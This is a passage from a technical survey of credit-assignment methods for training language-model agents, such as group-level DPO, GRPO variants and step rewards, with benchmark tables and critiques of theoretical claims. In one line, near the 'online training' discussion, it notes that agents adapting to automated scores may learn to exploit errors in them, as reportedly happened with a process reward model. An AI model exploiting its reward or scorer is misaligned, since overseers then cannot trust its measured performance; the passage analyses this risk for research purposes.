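- "Uncertainty" starts a new group wherever the agent is unsure what to do next. It measures this by entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions, and cuts at the 20% of steps with the highest values.
- "Semantic" has GPT-4o read the trajectory and divide it by sub-task.

For each expert group, the imitation-trained agent receives the history before it and acts for the same number of steps. The expert's $k$ steps are the preferred behaviour and the agent's $k$ steps the dispreferred one:

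$$M_{\text{group}} = \sum_{j=t}^{t+k-1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_j \mid h^w_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_j \mid h^w_j)} - \sum_{j=t}^{t+k-1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_j \mid h^l_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_j \mid h^l_j)}$$

With $k = 1$ this is a single-action contrast.

The agent then finishes the task five times after each group, and the average final reward is the group's estimated reward, $\hat r(G)$. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with three rollouts that start after an agent has washed an apple it must put in the fridge. Two succeed and one fails because the agent doesn't open the fridge door first, so the group's estimated reward is 0.67.

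The full loss adds four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{trajectory}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}$$

The last three are DPO losses, and the step term uses IPR's remainder contrasts. HPL is therefore IPR with a group term added.

Gao and colleagues train on the group pairs in a planned order, called a curriculum. They divide the pairs into three classes by length and three by reward gap, $\Delta R = \hat r(G_w) - \hat r(G_l)$. On ALFWorld, the boundaries are 3 and 6 steps for length, and 0.7 and 0.4 for the gap. Training begins with short groups that have a large gap. The second phase adds short groups with a medium gap and medium-length groups with a large gap, and the third uses all the pairs.

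Gao and colleagues compare this to a person who learns simple skills first. The order also puts the most reliable labels first. Suppose two groups each lead to success half the time. With five rollouts after each, the expert's group will still have a measured success rate at least 0.4 higher in 17% of cases, but at least 0.7 higher in only 1%. The pairs from the first phase stay in the data for the other two, so the agent trains on the most reliable labels throughout.

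### Where the improvement comes from

The table gives averages of six scores, two each from ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode-SQL, where the agent answers questions by querying a database. Gao and colleagues used two sizes of Qwen2.5 and three random seeds. The standard deviations of these averages are between 0.4 and 0.9.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SFT) | 52.01 | 60.93 |
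| ETO | 55.43 | 63.47 |
| IPR | 55.49 | 63.82 |
| HPL, Fixed-N | 58.45 | 65.20 |
| HPL, Fixed-K | 56.74 | 66.29 |
| HPL, Uncertainty | 56.95 | 66.93 |
| HPL, Semantic | 59.44 | 67.28 |

All versions of HPL beat IPR, but with the larger model, about three quarters of the best version's lead comes from ALFWorld. On each of the other two benchmarks, the lead is 1.0 to 1.5 points, or two or three of the 200 test tasks. Those benchmarks also allow only ten steps per attempt, so there is less to gain from dividing an attempt into parts.

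GPT-4o's groups performed best for both models, although their lead over the uncertainty rule was within the noise for the larger one. The two fixed rules take no account of what the agent is doing, so they can split a sub-task in half. They still produced between a third and three quarters of the improvement over IPR, depending on the rule and the model. Keeping sub-tasks intact probably helps, but much of the benefit seems to come from adding comparisons that start at a shared history and stop after a few steps.

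The curriculum contributes a good deal too:

| Version of HPL | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full curriculum | 58.73 | 67.81 |
| Ordered by reward gap only | 58.25 | 66.94 |
| Ordered by length only | 57.52 | 66.74 |
| No curriculum | 57.58 | 65.30 |

These figures are reported without standard deviations and appear to come from single runs. With the larger model, HPL without a curriculum averages only about 1.5 points more than IPR, and the curriculum adds another 2.5. With the smaller model, the group pairs matter more, and ordering by length alone has no effect.

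Gao and colleagues also removed each DPO loss in turn from the larger model's training. Removing the group loss reduced performance the most on every benchmark, and they conclude that groups are the main source of HPL's success. But the curriculum applies only to group pairs, so removing the group loss also removes the curriculum, and their effects can't be separated in this experiment.

Collecting the extra data takes fairly few model calls for a rollout method. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, IPR's step-level pairs took about 750,000 calls and the semantic groups about 221,000. HPL uses both, so it needs more calls than IPR. Dropping the step-level loss would avoid most of HPL's calls but reduce performance somewhat.

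### The bias and variance proposition

Gao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. A short comparison ignores what happens after it ends, which introduces bias. In exchange, one trajectory yields several comparisons, which should reduce variance, meaning how much the loss changes from one dataset to another. Their proposition covers trajectories of $T$ steps, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, a maximum reward $R_{\max}$ and any tolerance $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If the group length is

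$$k = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}} \right\rceil$$

then

$$\text{Bias}(\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}) \le \min\{\text{Bias}(\mathcal{L}_{\text{trajectory}}), \text{Bias}(\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}})\} + \epsilon$$

$$\text{Var}(\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}) \le \frac{C \log(1/\epsilon)}{T} \min\{\text{Var}(\mathcal{L}_{\text{trajectory}}), \text{Var}(\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}})\}$$

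where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $T$. Groups would then be almost as unbiased as the alternatives and, for long trajectories, far less variable.

The proof in the appendix assumes that every group has the same length $k$, that $k$ is smaller than $T$, and that groups from the same trajectory are statistically independent. The two best versions of HPL break the first assumption, since their groups vary in length.

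The second assumption fails for realistic values. All three benchmarks give a single reward at the end, which Gao and colleagues model with $\gamma$ close to 1. With their $\beta$ of 0.3, a maximum reward of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula requires groups of 637 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. Even for $\gamma = 0.9$ it requires 39 steps, more than the maximum of 30 in an ALFWorld attempt.

Groups from one trajectory are probably not independent either. They share a task, a room and an expert, so an oddity in one is likely to recur in the next. Averaging four groups whose losses have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 37.5%, compared with 75% if they were independent.

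The comparison with step-level training also contains an error. The appendix shows that the variance of the step-level loss shrinks in proportion to $1/(NT)$ for $N$ trajectories. The variance of the group loss shrinks at the same rate for a fixed $k$, so, contrary to the proposition, its advantage can't keep growing with $T$. The comparison with whole trajectories doesn't have this problem, but it still requires independence.

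Finally, the proof covers a comparison that ignores everything after the group, whereas HPL's rollouts continue to the end of the task. The error that matters in practice depends on how well the imitation-trained agent finishes the task. The proposition leaves this out, so the support for HPL is experimental.

### Segments of a conversation

A second group-level method comes from dialogue, where a single remark seldom settles a negotiation. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, trained agents on SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations in which two characters pursue private goals. GPT-4o scores each conversation from 0 to 10 for the goal and from −5 to 5 for the relationship between the characters. Their method, segment-level DPO, builds pairs as follows:

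1. The agent holds conversations, and those with a goal score below 7 count as failures.
2. GPT-4o picks a turn in the failed conversation that mattered for the goal and could have been better.
3. The agent restarts from just before that turn five times. The best new conversation goes forward if it scores higher than the failed one.
4. GPT-4o selects the part of the better conversation that explains its higher score. The same number of turns from the failed conversation becomes the dispreferred segment.

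The fourth step removes material such as closing pleasantries. It left 1,019 pairs, 89% of them with segments of three turns.

The equal lengths have a theoretical purpose. In the derivation behind DMPO, every turn contributes the same constant, so the constants cancel if both sides have the same number of turns. Ma and colleagues call their loss rigorous, but it gives every turn equal weight, as ordinary DPO does, while the derivation gives earlier turns more weight.

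An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B varied segment length. The table gives goal scores when the agent talks to a copy of itself and when it talks to GPT-4o.

| Dispreferred turns | Preferred turns | With itself | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Length chosen by GPT-4o | Same | 8.56 | 8.13 |
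| All that remain | All that remain | 8.19 | 7.97 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 | 7.68 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| 3 | 1 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Collapsed | Collapsed |

Comparing three turns worked better than comparing single turns or all the remaining turns, which supports comparing groups of steps. Across both scores and three conversation partners, segment-level DPO averaged 5.63, compared with 5.45 for ETO, 5.34 for DPO on single turns and 5.16 for imitation.

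Ma and colleagues attribute the poor results for unequal lengths to constants that no longer cancel, but that doesn't explain why training collapsed only when the dispreferred segment was longer. A more likely reason is that such pairs contain more text to make less likely than to reinforce, and the loss had no SFT anchor to limit the damage.

The results come from a single test run, and GPT-4o both selected the training segments and scored the conversations, so the agent may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o scores highly. But a judge can assess conduct as well as outcome, as the relationship score already does to some extent. A similar judge could flag the group of steps in which the kitchen agent discards the letter, which HPL's rollouts would miss.

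### A decisive step inside a group

Grouping reduces the credit assignment problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a group covers steps 8 to 10 of the kitchen example, with the letter at step 9. The group's margin is $d_8 + d_9 + d_{10}$, so the loss can fall even if the whole increase in the margin comes from the two neutral steps, 8 and 10. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that a dispreferred segment of fixed length may also miss some of the errors.

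A bad step can also earn positive credit when the task ends well. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which assigns credit to segments of tool use, gives the example of a poor search query that is credited because the agent recovers later. Its method reduces this problem by scoring each segment on the change between its start and its end. HPL is exposed to the problem because it scores a group of steps by the final reward.

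One reply is to train on several levels at once, so that comparisons of different lengths overlap. If attempts that branch at step 9 differ in quality and attempts that branch at step 10 do not, the difference must come from step 9. HPL's step-level pairs can provide this evidence, although each pair still runs to the end of the attempt.

Some evidence from online reinforcement learning supports mixing levels of credit. In an ALFWorld experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 85.9% success with credit for whole attempts only, 84.6% with credit for steps only and 93.1% with an equal mixture. Adjusting the mixture according to each step's estimated importance raised success to 96.9%. Shuffling those estimates among the steps lowered it to 88.5%, so adjusting the mixture with poor estimates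 was worse than keeping it fixed.

Another reply is to give more weight to groups that contain an important action. *HISR* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to predict one missing action from the rest of the trajectory, including the later steps. An action counts as important if this model gives it a much higher probability than the agent did beforehand. *HISR* adds up these importance scores within each segment and uses them to scale the segment's reward. On ALFWorld, success was 78.4% with neither segments nor weights, 80.6% with segments alone, 82.1% with weights alone and 83.6% with both. The weights helped slightly more than the segments, though the differences amount to a few test tasks. Because the weights scale the reward of a whole segment, a neutral step still shares the credit of an important step next to it.

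Lu and colleagues also found that steps do not always need to be grouped. GPT-4o judged that 89.3% of their WebShop trajectories required no grouping because each step was already a sub-task. In ALFWorld, by contrast, more than half of the segments contained at least two steps. This is consistent with HPL's small gains on WebShop.

The length of a group can also depend on the mistake it should correct. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model compares failed attempts with an expert's and selects the shortest run of expert steps that avoids the failure. Its instructions exclude steps that merely provide context. The run might contain all three actions at the fridge in the apple example, but only the question to the owner in the letter example.

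## The case for step-level credit in online reinforcement learning

Preference pairs cover only histories already collected from an expert or from the agent earlier in training. As the agent changes, it reaches histories that the pairs do not cover. Online reinforcement learning collects new data throughout training. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, compares its attempts, adjusts its behaviour and makes new attempts. Recent methods are designed to make these comparisons as precise as step-level pairs without requiring anyone to build the pairs.

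### Comparing attempts in a group

Reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Here the advantage compares an action with the agent's average result from the same history under its current policy, not under the best one. Older methods train a second network to predict that average. GRPO avoids this by having the agent attempt the same task several times, usually eight, and using the group's average reward as the prediction:

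$$A(\tau_i) = \frac{R(\tau_i) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token the agent wrote in the two successes and lowers the probability of every token it wrote in the six failures. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

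GRPO therefore penalises the sound steps in a failed attempt, just as DPO does when applied to whole trajectories. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a success-or-failure reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times lower than for a single response.

### Repeated visits to the same state

Eight attempts at one task often pass through the same place, such as a page of search results, and continue differently from there. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences to compare single actions. Their method, GiGPO, looks for identical environment states within a group of attempts and collects the actions the agent took from each. It scores each action by its discounted return, which counts later rewards for less:

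$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

The step advantage is this return minus the average return of all actions from the same state. GiGPO adds it to the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt, with equal weight.

In a WebShop example, one attempt opens the wrong product, goes back to the results, opens the right one and buys it. Another attempt clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the product. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a reward of 1 for the purchase, the return is 0.95 for opening the right product, 0.86 for opening the wrong one and 0 for clicking "next page". These returns rank the three actions correctly, but opening the wrong product still gets a positive step advantage, because the agent recovered and the return is above the average of 0.60.

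GiGPO in effect uses repeated visits to find decision points, the states where the return depends on the action. If the returns from a state are equal, the step advantage is zero. One version of GiGPO also divides by the standard deviation of the returns. This weakens the distinction, because a small chance difference at a neutral step then counts as much as a large difference at a decisive one. In practice, the versions with and without this division scored about the same.

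With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the version without this division completed 90.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 75.2% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. It needs no extra rollouts, and its additional calculations take about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. Removing either the step advantage or the whole-attempt advantage lowered success rates.

States repeat often in ALFWorld, where fewer than 35% of the distinct states in a group occurred only once. Some of this repetition comes from the agent's mistakes, since an untrained agent often walks in circles. Late in training, all eight attempts in a group tend to follow the same route. States still repeat, but the agent takes much the same action each time, so there are few different actions to compare.

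### When states rarely repeat

In *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training*, Yuan, Gong and colleagues (2025) describe exact repeats of a state as "virtually nonexistent" in large text environments. GiGPO will treat a web page as new even if only an advertisement or a timestamp has changed. If no state repeats, GiGPO becomes plain GRPO. A developer can relax the test for whether two states are equivalent, but a loose test groups states that call for different actions.

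Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, replace the yes-or-no test with a weight. Their method, ProxMO, compares an action's return with a weighted average of returns from other attempts at the same task:

$$w_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{sim}(s_i, s_j)}{0.1}\right)$$

The similarity, $\text{sim}$, depends on the words that two states share, with more weight on rarer words. A state with a similarity of 0.9 counts 2.7 times as much as one with 0.8. ProxMO reached 94.5% on ALFWorld and 76.5% on WebShop, and training took about 1% longer than with GRPO.

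As printed, however, the formula counts each attempt among its own peers. If the other seven states have a similarity of only 0.5, the attempt's own return gets about 95% of the weight, and the step advantage almost disappears. Unusual states would therefore still get little step-level credit.

The opposite problem is that two states can look identical even though the agent has made different progress. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that repeatedly visit an empty toilet-paper hanger without having found a roll. The hanger looks the same to an agent already holding a roll, so comparing the two agents' next actions confuses the effect of the action with the effect of holding the roll.

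Zhang explains that the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the difference between two actions if one restores the complete state, tries both actions from it and lets each attempt continue under the same conditions. Matching only the text does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. When a hidden factor affects both the action and the result, it can be impossible to determine even whether the credit should be positive or negative.

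CCPO, from Han and colleagues, compares steps with identical observations but gives more weight to those with a similar recent history. It also considers how many steps the agent has taken and how many different places it has seen. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, giving all these steps equal weight lowered success from 96.9% to 93.2% on ALFWorld and from 75.0% to 72.4% on WebShop. Unlike ProxMO, CCPO leaves out steps from the attempt being evaluated. Including them reduced success by 6 points on ALFWorld and 19 on WebShop.

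CCPO also estimates how much the agent's prospects improved over the next two steps. This helps with the WebShop example, because two steps after opening the wrong product, the agent is back on the same results page and its prospects have not improved.

### Branches of one tree

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces Tree-GRPO, which deliberately creates shared histories instead of relying on repeated states. It starts with a few complete attempts, picks random steps in each, and has the agent continue again from those steps. A new branch requires about half as much generation as a full attempt on average, so two starting attempts with two branches each yield six attempts for about the same amount of generation as four full ones.

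The paper argues that comparing branches in this way is equivalent to step-level DPO, apart from a weight. Suppose that from some history the agent wins with probability $p_w$, for a reward of 1, and loses with probability $p_l = 1 - p_w$, for a reward of 0. The average reward is $p_w$, so winning has an advantage of $1 - p_w = p_l$ and losing has an advantage of $-p_w$. Each outcome contributes to the update in proportion to its probability, so the average update is

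$$p_w\, p_l \,\big[\nabla \log p_w - \nabla \log p_l\big]$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to increase a quantity fastest. The corresponding update for DPO, without its reference policy and a constant factor, is

$$\sigma\big(\beta \log p_l - \beta \log p_w\big)\,\big[\nabla \log p_w - \nabla \log p_l\big]$$

The two updates differ only in their weights. If the agent wins half the time, the weight is 0.25 for reinforcement learning and 0.5 for DPO. If it wins only 1% of the time, the weight is 0.01 for reinforcement learning and 0.61 for DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. Reinforcement learning makes little progress when success is rare because the agent seldom produces a success to learn from, while DPO can learn from a stored success however unlikely the agent is to produce it.

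The derivation assumes that each history has one winning and one losing continuation, whereas a real agent has many of both. It also omits division by the standard deviation, which changes only the weight. The equivalence is to DPO on remainder contrasts, so neutral steps after the branching point still share the credit.

Training also collapsed when branches were compared only within a tree, in a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, two trees and two branches per tree. Adding a comparison across trees prevented the collapse, and the agent then answered 36.8% of questions that require several searches, compared with 31.8% for GRPO with the same budget. The gain was much larger when the budget allowed only two full attempts per question (31.6% against 14.9%), but only 1.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model with the standard budget of four. The paper reports no results for ALFWorld or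 WebShop.

### Step rewards from trajectory preferences

Another approach uses DPO to supply the step rewards for reinforcement learning. In iStar, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, the agent's latest attempts form pairs of better and worse trajectories. DPO trains a second model, $\pi_\phi$, on these pairs, with the agent's previous version, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, as the reference policy. The reward for one step is then

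$$r_\phi(h_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

This is the log-ratio that *From r to Q* identifies with the advantage of an action. Liu and colleagues normalise these rewards over all steps in the group and add the result to the advantage of the whole attempt. The method needs neither repeated states nor extra rollouts.

The theoretical argument shows that the DPO loss corresponds to a preference model with a reward for each step. It doesn't show that training finds the right rewards, since a model can rank the two kitchen attempts correctly while putting all the credit on the earphones. Online training makes this less likely, because it keeps producing new pairs in which the agent made both attempts.

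Liu and colleagues built this version of iStar on RLOO, a relative of GRPO. It completed 86.5% of tasks on WebShop, compared with 84.1% for GiGPO and 77.4% for RLOO. Its lead over GiGPO was larger in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which some mistakes are irreversible (91.7% against 85.9%). The way the step rewards are used also matters. In single runs on WebShop, adding them to the final reward gave 81.3%, while calculating a separate step advantage gave 89.1%.

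Liu and colleagues also tested iStar on the SOTOPIA conversations. They report a 48% improvement over GRPO in difficult conversations with GPT-4o, but the goal score rose from 6.68 to 7.16 out of 10, an increase of 7%.

### Evidence from other tasks

The methods above compare attempts at a single task, so eight attempts may provide very little evidence about a particular choice. *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, November 2026) combines evidence from tasks with different objects. It uses hand-written rules that describe how far the agent has progressed and what each action does for the goal. Picking up a remote control in one task and a CD in another both count as "acquire an unplaced target". Taking an object back out of its destination counts as a different kind of action.

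For every action, BLPO calculates how much better its return was than the average from the same observation in the same task. This prevents easy tasks from making their actions look good. It then averages these differences over tasks in a memory where the weight of old evidence halves every eight updates. If $q(z,u)$ is the average for action type $u$ at stage of progress $z$, and $\bar q(z)$ is the mean over the alternatives, the advantage is

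$$A_{\text{progress}} = \frac{n}{n+4} \cdot \frac{q(z,u) - \bar q(z)}{s(z,u)}$$

Here $n$ measures how many distinct situations support the comparison, and $s$ grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. When four situations support the comparison, the advantage gets half its full weight. BLPO combines this advantage with a comparison within the task, similar to GiGPO's, and with the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

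This can give positive credit to sound steps in failed attempts. In one failed WebShop attempt, the agent selected the blanket size the customer wanted. The comparison within the task gave this step negative credit, but selecting requested shirt sizes and shoe colours had helped in other tasks, so its combined step credit was positive. Late in training, the shared memory provided step-level credit for 52% of ALFWorld decisions and 22% of WebShop decisions where the comparison within the task provided none.

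With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, BLPO completed 74.0% of WebShop tasks. The rate fell to 68.5% without the shared memory and to 67.0% when the memory could use evidence only from the same task. The improvement therefore seems to come from combining evidence across tasks, since the same rules didn't help when limited to evidence from one task.

The rules are specific to each environment, and whoever writes them decides which differences matter. Rules about tidying might treat a letter and a sweet wrapper as the same kind of object, losing the distinction the kitchen agent needs. But a category for "items that may belong to someone" would let the agent apply what it learned from the earphones to the letter.

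### Current scores

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. The GRPO and GiGPO figures are from Feng and colleagues.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 90.2 | 75.2 |
| ProxMO | 94.5 | 76.5 |
| CCPO | 97.4 | 79.4 |
| BLPO | 97.1 | 79.4 |
| iStar | – | 86.5 |

The ranking of the newer methods is uncertain. With the same model, GRPO scored 66.1% on WebShop in tests by Feng and colleagues, 72.9% in tests by Han and colleagues and 80.1% in tests by Liu and colleagues. These scores differ by more than most methods do from each other. Liu and colleagues also report the best score reached during training, which favours all the methods in their comparison. Yuan and colleagues report 80.6% with only 1.5 billion parameters. The steady improvement over GRPO within each paper is more convincing than any ranking across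 papers.

ALFWorld has also become too easy to separate the best methods. Han and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no training on the environment, completed 96.4% of the 140 test tasks, about one task fewer than CCPO. Gemini completed only 49.2% of the WebShop tasks, so training still makes a large difference there.

### What online training requires

Online training requires far more attempts than most preference methods. BLPO makes 160 updates, each using 16 tasks with eight attempts per task, for a total of 20,480 attempts. A run on ALFWorld took 15.5 hours on four A100 processors. Making this many attempts is practical in a simulated house, but much less so with a paid search service or real customers. Agentic-DPO matched GRPO on tau-bench with training steps that took about an eighth as long, although it needed expert trajectories.

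Liu and colleagues found that GRPO clearly outperformed DPO on whole conversations in SOTOPIA, even when DPO also used new conversations from the current agent. Fresh data therefore don't explain all of GRPO's advantage there.

Exploration is also a safety problem, because an agent can learn from its own attempts not to throw letters away only by throwing some away. A simulation makes this harmless but may not include everything that could go wrong in a real home. A single-action contrast can instead use a bad action that no agent has carried out. iStar allows especially free exploration because it drops the penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

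Finally, online training needs a score for every new attempt. People can label a few hundred pairs but not 20,000 attempts, so a program or a model has to do the scoring. Because the agent keeps adapting to the scores, it may learn to exploit errors in them, as happened with Choudhury's process reward model.

### Conduct in the reward

Online reinforcement learning can teach an agent a behaviour only if that behaviour affects the reward. If the reward measures only whether the kitchen is tidy, GiGPO may even reinforce throwing the letter away. Suppose the agent finishes at step 12 if it throws the letter away at step 9, but at step 14 if it asks the owner and waits for a reply. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted return from step 9 is 0.86 for throwing the letter away and 0.77 for asking.

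An immediate penalty of more than about 0.08 for discarding the letter would reverse this order. Comparing actions would then also locate the mistake without a separate step label. But a penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. If success earns 1 and a violation subtracts 0.5, the agent still gains by breaking the rule whenever doing so raises its chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

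Rules that depend on earlier events are harder to teach. If GiGPO matches states by the current page alone, it has the same weakness as Verma's recipe and compares refunds the customer has confirmed with ones the customer hasn't. In the CCPO and BLPO experiments, the agent saw only the current observation and its two previous steps, so it couldn't have followed such a rule if the confirmation came earlier. A longer context would remove that obstacle.

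iStar's second model could learn about conduct from comparisons of whole attempts, but Liu and colleagues trained it only on outcomes and goal completion, and the other half of iStar's advantage still needs a score for each attempt. Counting how many comparisons each attempt wins, as in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, would provide one.

No reward helps if the agent never tries the better action. An agent that asks about the letter 1% of the time has an 8% chance of asking at least once in eight attempts. Most groups of eight would therefore have no attempt that asks to compare with throwing the letter away. A preference pair can include the question from the start, because an expert or a person can write it.

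## What the steps that do not matter contribute

The gradient of the DPO loss shows that the effects of some neutral steps cancel, while others add noise. Defenders of whole-trajectory comparison expect these effects to cancel, and supporters of sparse contrast leave the steps out as noise, so each side is right about only some neutral steps.

Neutral steps come in three kinds:

- *Shared steps* come before the first difference. The action and the history are the same in both trajectories, as in steps 1 to 3.
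- *Repeated actions* come after the first difference. The agent does the same thing in both trajectories but after different histories, as in steps 5 to 8 and 10 to 12.
- *Incidental differences* are actions that differ without making either trajectory better. For example, one agent might sweep before wiping and the other wipe before sweeping.

### The gradient for each kind

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. For one pair, the gradient is

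$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid h^w_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid h^l_t)\right]$$

The bracket sets the direction of the update, and the factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$ scales the update's size. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls towards zero as the margin grows.

A shared step adds the same term to both sums, so the term cancels exactly throughout training. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, derive this for text and point out that if the model is unsure of a correct token before the first difference, DPO does nothing to make it surer. An agent that often opens the wrong cupboard at step 2 won't improve at that step by training on pairs that share it.

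A repeated action leaves a remainder:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h^w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h^l)$$

This is zero if the two histories affect the model in the same way, but they need not. Suppose the agent wipes the table with probability $p_w = \sigma(s + c)$ if it asked about the earphones and $p_l = \sigma(s - c)$ if it threw them away. Here $s$ is its general tendency to wipe the table, and $c$ is how far that tendency depends on its earlier conduct. The action's part of the margin, $d$, then changes at these rates:

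$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial s} = p_l - p_w \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial d}{\partial c} = 2 - p_w - p_l$$

When training starts, $p_w = p_l$, so the updates to $s$ cancel, but the updates to $c$ do not. The change in $c$ makes the agent more likely to wipe the table after asking and less likely to wipe it after throwing the earphones away, which nobody intended to teach. More data won't average this out, because asking is always part of the preferred history.

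When the two trajectories in a pair differ in a step that doesn't matter, the effects of that step don't cancel within the pair. If the preferred agent happened to sweep first, training reinforces sweeping first as strongly as asking about the earphones. These effects cancel only across a balanced set of pairs, where sweeping first is as common in the rejected trajectories as in the preferred ones. Without that balance, the agent wrongly learns to favour sweeping first.

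### The kitchen example with numbers

Let each of the seven repeated actions start with a probability of 50%, which is not low for an action that includes a sentence of reasoning. Let the agent ask about each item 20% of the time. We hold $s$ fixed and follow the gradient until the margin reaches 10, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.31 with $\beta = 0.1$. The result depends on whether the repeated actions contribute and whether they share a parameter:

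| What contributes to the margin | Asks at step 4 | Each routine action, after asking | Each routine action, after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 4 and 9 only | 97% | 50% | 50% |
| All steps, with a separate $c$ for each routine action | 43% | 75% | 25% |
| All steps, with one $c$ for all seven routine actions | 23% | 80% | 20% |

The loss is the same in every row, but in the last row 96% of the margin comes from routine actions, and the choice at step 4 has hardly changed. A parameter that affects seven actions receives a gradient contribution from each, and any change to it counts seven times in the margin.

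This result is derived from a very simple model, not measured, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the agent takes each routine action 50% of the time. If that figure were 99%, these actions would contribute only about 1% of the margin's early growth, even with one shared parameter. Short, predictable clicks are therefore almost harmless, and most of the danger comes from the reasoning text, which is less predictable.

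The gate adds to the problem. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang et al., 2026) splits $\beta M$ into a part $k$ from less common tokens and a part $h$ from very common ones. The gate is then $\sigma(-k-h)$ instead of $\sigma(-k)$, so growth in $h$ also slows learning on the tokens that carry the preference. The same applies to steps. If training in the last row continues until $\beta M$ reaches 4, the gate falls to 0.018 and the pair almost stops affecting the agent, even though the agent still asks at step 4 only 35% of the time.

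For incidental differences, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, provide a useful formula. If preferred and dispreferred behaviours are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the task and $y$ the behaviour. A habit that is equally common on both sides stays as it was. But suppose 55% of preferred trajectories and 45% of dispreferred ones sweep first, perhaps because the expert who supplied the preferred ones tends to. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, and an agent that began with no preference ends up sweeping first 98% of the time. Real training stops well before this minimum, but the direction is the same.

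### How much of the gradient cancels

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, measured cancellation in five models. Before any training, they computed each parameter's gradient for a pair of chat replies and counted how many were close to zero. They did the same for imitating the preferred reply alone.

| Model | Parameters | Near-zero entries, DPO (%) | Near-zero entries, SFT (%) |
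|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 91.3 | 3.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 94.8 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 90.9 | 19.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 92.5 | 16.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 92.1 | 13.6 |

Sasaki and Sato attribute the difference to tokens that appear in both replies, especially near the beginning. The contrast holds at every size, but it may be exaggerated. Their DPO gradient includes the factor $\beta$, often around 0.1, and their SFT gradient does not. A fixed cut-off would therefore count more DPO entries as near zero even if nothing cancelled.

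It is also unclear whether shared openings explain much of the cancellation. Saini and colleagues found that 69 kinds of token made up 86% of the overlap between paired replies in one of the chat datasets that Sasaki and Sato used for other experiments. Most of that overlap probably consists of common words and punctuation in different contexts, where cancellation is not exact. We also can't tell from a count of parameters which tokens produced the part of the gradient that remains, so an agent's remaining 8% could still come mainly from routine steps.

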